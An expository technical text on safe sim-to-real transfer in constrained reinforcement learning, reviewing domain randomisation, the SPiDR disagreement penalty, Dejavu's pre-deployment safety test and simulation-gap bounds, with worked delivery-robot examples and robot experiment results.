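On two robots, a small race car and a four-legged walker, policies that met their cost limit in simulation exceeded it in reality. Engineers had written both simulators by hand, so their errors did not come from a shortage of data from unsafe states. The experiments still show that a policy can exceed a limit because its training environment differs from reality, and that penalizing uncertain predictions can prevent this.

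### Four possible results of a transfer

Recognising model exploitation after a transfer requires the predicted and realised values of both return and cost. The table gives four possible results for the delivery robot, whose limit is 0.01 falls per trip.

| Result | Predicted return | Realised return | Predicted cost | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 9.95 | 9.95 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
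| Both worsen | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return holds, cost rises | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Return falls, cost holds | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the robot crosses the ledge. In the last, it takes the detour but gets stuck half the time, which is a task failure, not a safety violation. If both values worsen, the robot violates its limit, but its return halves and the operators would soon notice. Only the third row matches the worry that an agent can still perform its task well while violating a limit it predicted it would respect.

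Even that result leaves the cause uncertain, because late camera images or a faulty cost predictor could also make the robot fall. Attributing the fall to the dynamics requires a comparison in which only the dynamics change.

The number of trials also matters. Over 20 trips with a 5% risk of falling, the average return typically varies by about 0.5 by chance, as much as the shortfall in the third row.

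### Hand-built simulators and learned models

A hand-built simulator calculates the next state from equations of motion. It can be wrong because a parameter, such as the friction between wheel and stone, has the wrong value, or because the equations omit an effect, such as tyre deformation in a turn. Rare situations pose no special problem, since engineers can simulate a robot crossing a ledge a million times. However, these simulated crossings will not correct a wrong friction value, whereas data from real crossings would correct a learned model.

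The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers run many copies of the simulator with different parameters, hoping the range includes the real values, and train one policy on all of them. A safety constraint requires the policy to keep its average cost over the copies below a limit. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is a 1% risk of falling. Nine of its ten simulators have a dry ledge with a 0.1% risk, and one has a wet ledge with a 5% risk. The average risk is 0.59%, so the robot crosses. If the real ledge is wet, the risk is five times the limit, even though one of the simulators modelled the ledge correctly.

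*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proposes that the agent work out from its first real experiences which kind of environment it is in, and take less risk while it is unsure. For example, a delivery robot might notice its wheels slipping on wet pavement and avoid a ledge, but this would not help if the ledge were the only slippery place.

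The real-world tests of learned models, such as the van trials, Cao and Bansal's robot-arm study and *SafeDojo*, did not give all four numbers, so the clearest comparisons of predicted and realised cost come from hand-built simulators.

### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

Domain randomisation can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. An action leads either to a state that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. Suppose the simulators put the chance of the costly state at 55% for one action and 50% for another, while the real chances are 60% and 55%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost limit of 54.45, the agent chooses the first action, because its predicted cost exactly meets the limit. The realised cost and return are both 59.4, so the agent exceeds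 the limit, but someone who watched only the return would think the transfer had gone better than expected.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. Let $f_\xi$ be the simulator with parameters $\xi$. As and colleagues first bound the real cost:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[J_c(\pi,f_\xi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}_{f_\xi}(s,a)\,W\big(f_\xi(s,a),f^*(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

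$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. $L$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. This is the cost simulation lemma behind CAP, but with a different measure of distance and averaged over the simulators.

The agent then trains on the penalised cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L\,\max_\xi W\big(f_\xi(s,a),f^*(s,a)\big).$$

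If a policy's average penalised cost in the simulators is within the limit, its cost on the real system is too. The penalty in the paper has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem still holds with this factor, but the penalty is 100 times larger than necessary when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Nobody can calculate either version, because both require the real dynamics $f^*$. SPiDR therefore uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each training step, it takes the current state and action, asks $n$ simulators with different parameters for the next state, and adds up the variances of their answers over all the state's components:

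$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

It then adds $\lambda v(s,a)$ to the cost, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight. The rest of the training stays the same, so the method works with any algorithm for constrained problems.

Suppose two simulators of the delivery robot predict that it will drift 1 cm and 3 cm sideways on the ledge. The variance is 1 cm², so with $\lambda = 0.02$ per cm² the penalty is 0.02, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 even if neither simulator predicts a fall. If they predict 1 cm and 1.2 cm on the pavement, their disagreement is a tenth as large, so the variance is a hundredth as large and the penalty is only 0.0002.

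### What the guarantee assumes

The safety theorem covers the exact penalty. To justify the substitute, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi W\big(f_\xi(s,a),f^*(s,a)\big) \le C_1 v(s,a) + C_2\varepsilon + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics, and each simulator, may differ from the average of all the simulators. Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms but not the second.

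The proof measures $\varepsilon$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something can happen in reality that is impossible in every simulator. If the wheels grip the ledge in every simulator but slip on the real one, the proof does not apply. Varying the parameters can therefore account for a wrong friction value, but the proof gives no guarantee when the simulators leave out some of the physics.

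The proof also requires the simulators' predictions to have some minimum spread everywhere, because simulators that share the same error would otherwise agree perfectly and receive no penalty. Given this spread, a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the remaining terms, but it also raises the penalty where the simulators are accurate, and there may then be no policy that meets the limit.

$L$ becomes large where the expected future cost changes abruptly. If moving the delivery robot by one centimetre changes its expected future cost from 0 to 1, $L$ is at least 100 per metre. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the error term in the bound below 0.01 would then require an average prediction error below about a thousandth of a millimetre. In practice, As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by experiment. They start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lower it in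 tests on the real robot until the real cost comes close to the limit. A large enough starting value can make the first deployment safe without any real data, but the final setting depends on real trials.

### The race car and the walking robot

The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder collisions had higher costs. The walking robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to move and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint was in the outer part of its range, where the legs can hit each other. As and colleagues trained every policy only in simulation, then tested each car policy in five real trials and each Go1 policy in ten.

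On both robots, the policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit on both robots. On the Go1, this was also true with a second training algorithm.

On the car, domain randomisation earned less real reward than SPiDR because it drove too fast and often overshot the goal. Unsafe behaviour and poor performance therefore occurred together, as in the second row of the table. On the Go1, the real reward fell below the simulated reward by about as much for the safe policy as for the unsafe one, so the drop did not indicate a violation. Of the real-robot results, this is the closest to the third row, although the return still fell between simulation and the real robot.

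The costs in these experiments were mostly mild and frequent, so a few trials were enough to measure them. Ten trials could not establish that a robot almost never has a serious accident. The tests also don't isolate the effect of the change in dynamics, because sensing changes too. On the real car, for example, the researchers had to estimate the speed by filtering position measurements.

As and colleagues also trained the car without a penalty but with a lower cost limit in simulation, to check whether the penalty does more than add general caution. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not to the permitted level. The comparison favours the targeted penalty but is not decisive, because they tried only two lower limits. One was zero, which the training algorithm failed to meet even in simulation.

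As and colleagues also tried RAMU, an earlier robust method that uses a single simulator and pessimistic value estimates. With RAMU, the Go1 followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. The researchers suggest that RAMU failed because it trained without randomised simulators.

### Transfers between simulators

Transfers from one simulator to another give better evidence about the cause, because researchers can change the dynamics and leave the cost function and sensors alone. On six tasks, As and colleagues did this. In one Safety Gym task, they varied only the motor strength during training and also changed the robot's mass and damping in the test.

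Policies trained with domain randomisation exceeded the cost limit in all six tests, while those trained with SPiDR never did. In every task, the difference between test and training cost was larger for domain randomisation than for SPiDR. The same policy faced the same cost function in both simulators, so the change in dynamics must have caused the extra cost. Most experiments with learned models lack this direct comparison of predicted and realised cost. It shows that wrong dynamics can make cost predictions too low, but because the researchers chose the changes in dynamics, it can't show how often a learned model would underestimate cost.

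In the simulated version of the car task, the training simulator ignored the forces between tyre and ground, and the test simulator included them. Only SPiDR met the limit. Its simulators all lacked these forces, so their disagreement can't have measured the forces' effect. Penalising disagreement may still have helped because the simulators disagree more about fast or violent manoeuvres, where tyre forces matter. Domain randomisation still broke the limit after the researchers widened the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, so more varied training did not achieve what the penalty did.

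As and colleagues also mapped the disagreement in a task where a cart swings up a pole. It was highest when the pole was nearly upright, when a small push can tip it either way. This supports the expectation that motion from unstable states is hard to predict. However, the constraint in this task limits the cart's position on its rail, and the upright pole is the goal, so high disagreement does not indicate an unsafe state here.

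### Testing each policy before deployment

A penalty makes safe policies more likely but does not check the policy the robot is about to run. Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose such a check, called Dejavu, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. It requires a baseline policy that is already running safely on the real system. A candidate trained in simulation replaces the baseline only if records of the baseline's runs show that the candidate would be safe.

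The check relies on importance weights, which count an event more heavily if the candidate would cause it more often than the baseline does. If $\pi$ is the baseline and $\pi'$ the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The average of $\sum_t \gamma^t w_t c_t$ over the baseline's trajectories equals the candidate's true expected cost. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline crosses the ledge on 10% of trips and the candidate would cross on 50%. Each recorded crossing then counts five times. If 1,000 trips include 100 crossings and five falls, the baseline's estimated cost is 0.005 and the candidate's is $5\times5/1000 = 0.025$. Only the baseline meets the limit of 0.01. This calculation doesn't use the simulator, so simulator errors can't make an unsafe candidate look safe.

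An estimate from limited data may still be too low by chance, so Dejavu uses a form of betting to decide when it has enough. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After scaling each weighted cost $Y_n$ and the limit $m$ to lie between 0 and 1, the capital after each trajectory is

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1+b_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where the gambler must choose the size of the bet, $b_n$, before seeing $Y_n$. If the candidate is unsafe, the capital is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu approves the candidate once the capital gets that high. The operators can check after every batch of data without raising the risk of a false approval.

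A long series of tests would eventually approve an unsafe policy by chance if each test had the same error rate. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk into shrinking shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and lets later tests use the risk left over from a successful test. In the experiments, this total was 7.5%, with another 2.5% allowed for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, regardless of the number of tests.

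Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks: a running cheetah with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazard zones, and a small grid with icy tiles. They used a second simulator as the real system and made the training simulator optimistic about the task. In the cheetah task, for instance, the "real" motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training. Across 20 runs per task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within the permitted rate.

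SPiDR was also safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than Dejavu. Its penalty had to be tuned separately for each task, with final weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The starting rule from the SPiDR paper would have given 7, 0.66 and 120, about 7 to 70 times the tuned weights. On the icy grid, the suggested penalty was so large that the researchers found no policy that could meet the limit. To tune the weights, they had to deploy policies with different penalties in the stand-in for the real system, and these deployments could themselves be unsafe.

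CPO, the model-free method that Zanger and colleagues extended, trained directly in the stand-in for the real system. It earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit, even though it had no learned model to exploit. High reward combined with violations is therefore not by itself a sign of model exploitation.

### The real data that testing needs

Avoiding dependence on the simulator takes a lot of real data. Suppose the delivery robot's weights never exceed 2.72, the cap in the experiments, and the test allows a 5% risk of a false approval. At the largest bet Dejavu allows, each trip without a fall raises the capital by about 0.18%. Reaching the required capital of 20 takes about 1,600 such trips. A fall with the maximum weight halves the capital, and recovering it takes about 375 more trips without a fall.

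In the cheetah task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps of "real" data per run. A robot taking 20 steps a second would have to run continuously for about five and a half days to collect this much. SPiDR used no "real" data, not counting the trials used to tune its penalty. A more accurate simulator can reduce the "real" data Dejavu needs, because the candidates are then more likely to have a real cost well below the limit.

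The data must also come from a baseline that sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. If the delivery robot's baseline always takes the detour, its records contain no information about the ledge. A candidate that crosses the ledge on half its trips would have an estimated cost of zero, because every recorded trip is a safe detour. The problem would show up in the average weight, which would be 0.5 instead of 1. Dejavu tries to avoid such cases by training each candidate to stay close to the baseline, which also limits how much the policy can improve in one step.

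The cap on the weights introduces another error. In the example with 100 recorded crossings, it reduces the weight of each from 5 to 2.72 and the candidate's estimated cost from 0.025 to 0.0136. The proof assumes that weights never reach the cap, in which case their average stays at 1. In the experiments by Tangri and Calliess, the average after capping was 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.80 in the cheetah task, so the assumption did not fully hold and the test could underestimate costs. The 10% guarantee therefore does not strictly cover these runs, although the deployed policies passed separate safety checks.

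Dejavu also assumes that the real dynamics stay the same and that trajectories are independent. Records from dry weather would not show that a policy is safe in the rain. Tangri and Calliess leave changing conditions to future work.

### Gap estimates near constraints

Both methods would benefit from a map of where a simulator is wrong. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate the error separately for each state and action, although they compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, not with a real robot. For each component $i$ of the state, they look for a function $g_i$ such that

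$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i(s,a)] - f_i(s,a)\big| \le g_i(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the mathematical model's prediction and $\hat f$ the simulator's random outcome. They sample a fine grid of states, run the simulator 1,000 times for each state and action, and fit $g_i$ to the differences. They then add margins for sampling error and for the states between grid points. A controller designed with these bounds treats every outcome within them as possible.

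The first test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a simulated arena with obstacles. The bound on its position error was about 0.112 and changed by less than 1% with speed. The bound did not depend on position, so it was no larger near the obstacles.

This is weak evidence that the error is uniform. Sangeerth and colleagues fitted a linear function, which can rise steadily across the arena but can't peak around an obstacle. Only about 0.01 of the bound came from the fitted function, and the rest was margin, which could hide any variation. The bound is also very loose. If the units are metres, it allows an error of 11 cm in a hundredth of a second, during which the robot moves at most 1 cm. There was also little reason to expect a larger error near an obstacle the robot had not touched.

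The second test, with a pendulum, used a function that could curve. The controller had to keep the pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. For a motionless pendulum with no torque, the bound on the error in speed was 0.1187 at 0 radians, 0.1189 in the middle of the range and 0.1203 at 0.2 radians. The bound rose by about 1% towards the upper limit, so this test does not show a clear rise near the constraints either.

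The bounds still improved safety. The TurtleBot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller from the researchers' earlier work, which ignored the simulator's randomness. With the new bounds, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so its true collision rate from that starting point was probably below 0.3%. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even if some individual trajectories hit it.

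Mapping the error this way took almost nine hours of simulation for a robot with three state variables. Doing the same on a real robot would require placing it in thousands of exact positions, including dangerous ones, and repeating each action many times. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real data.
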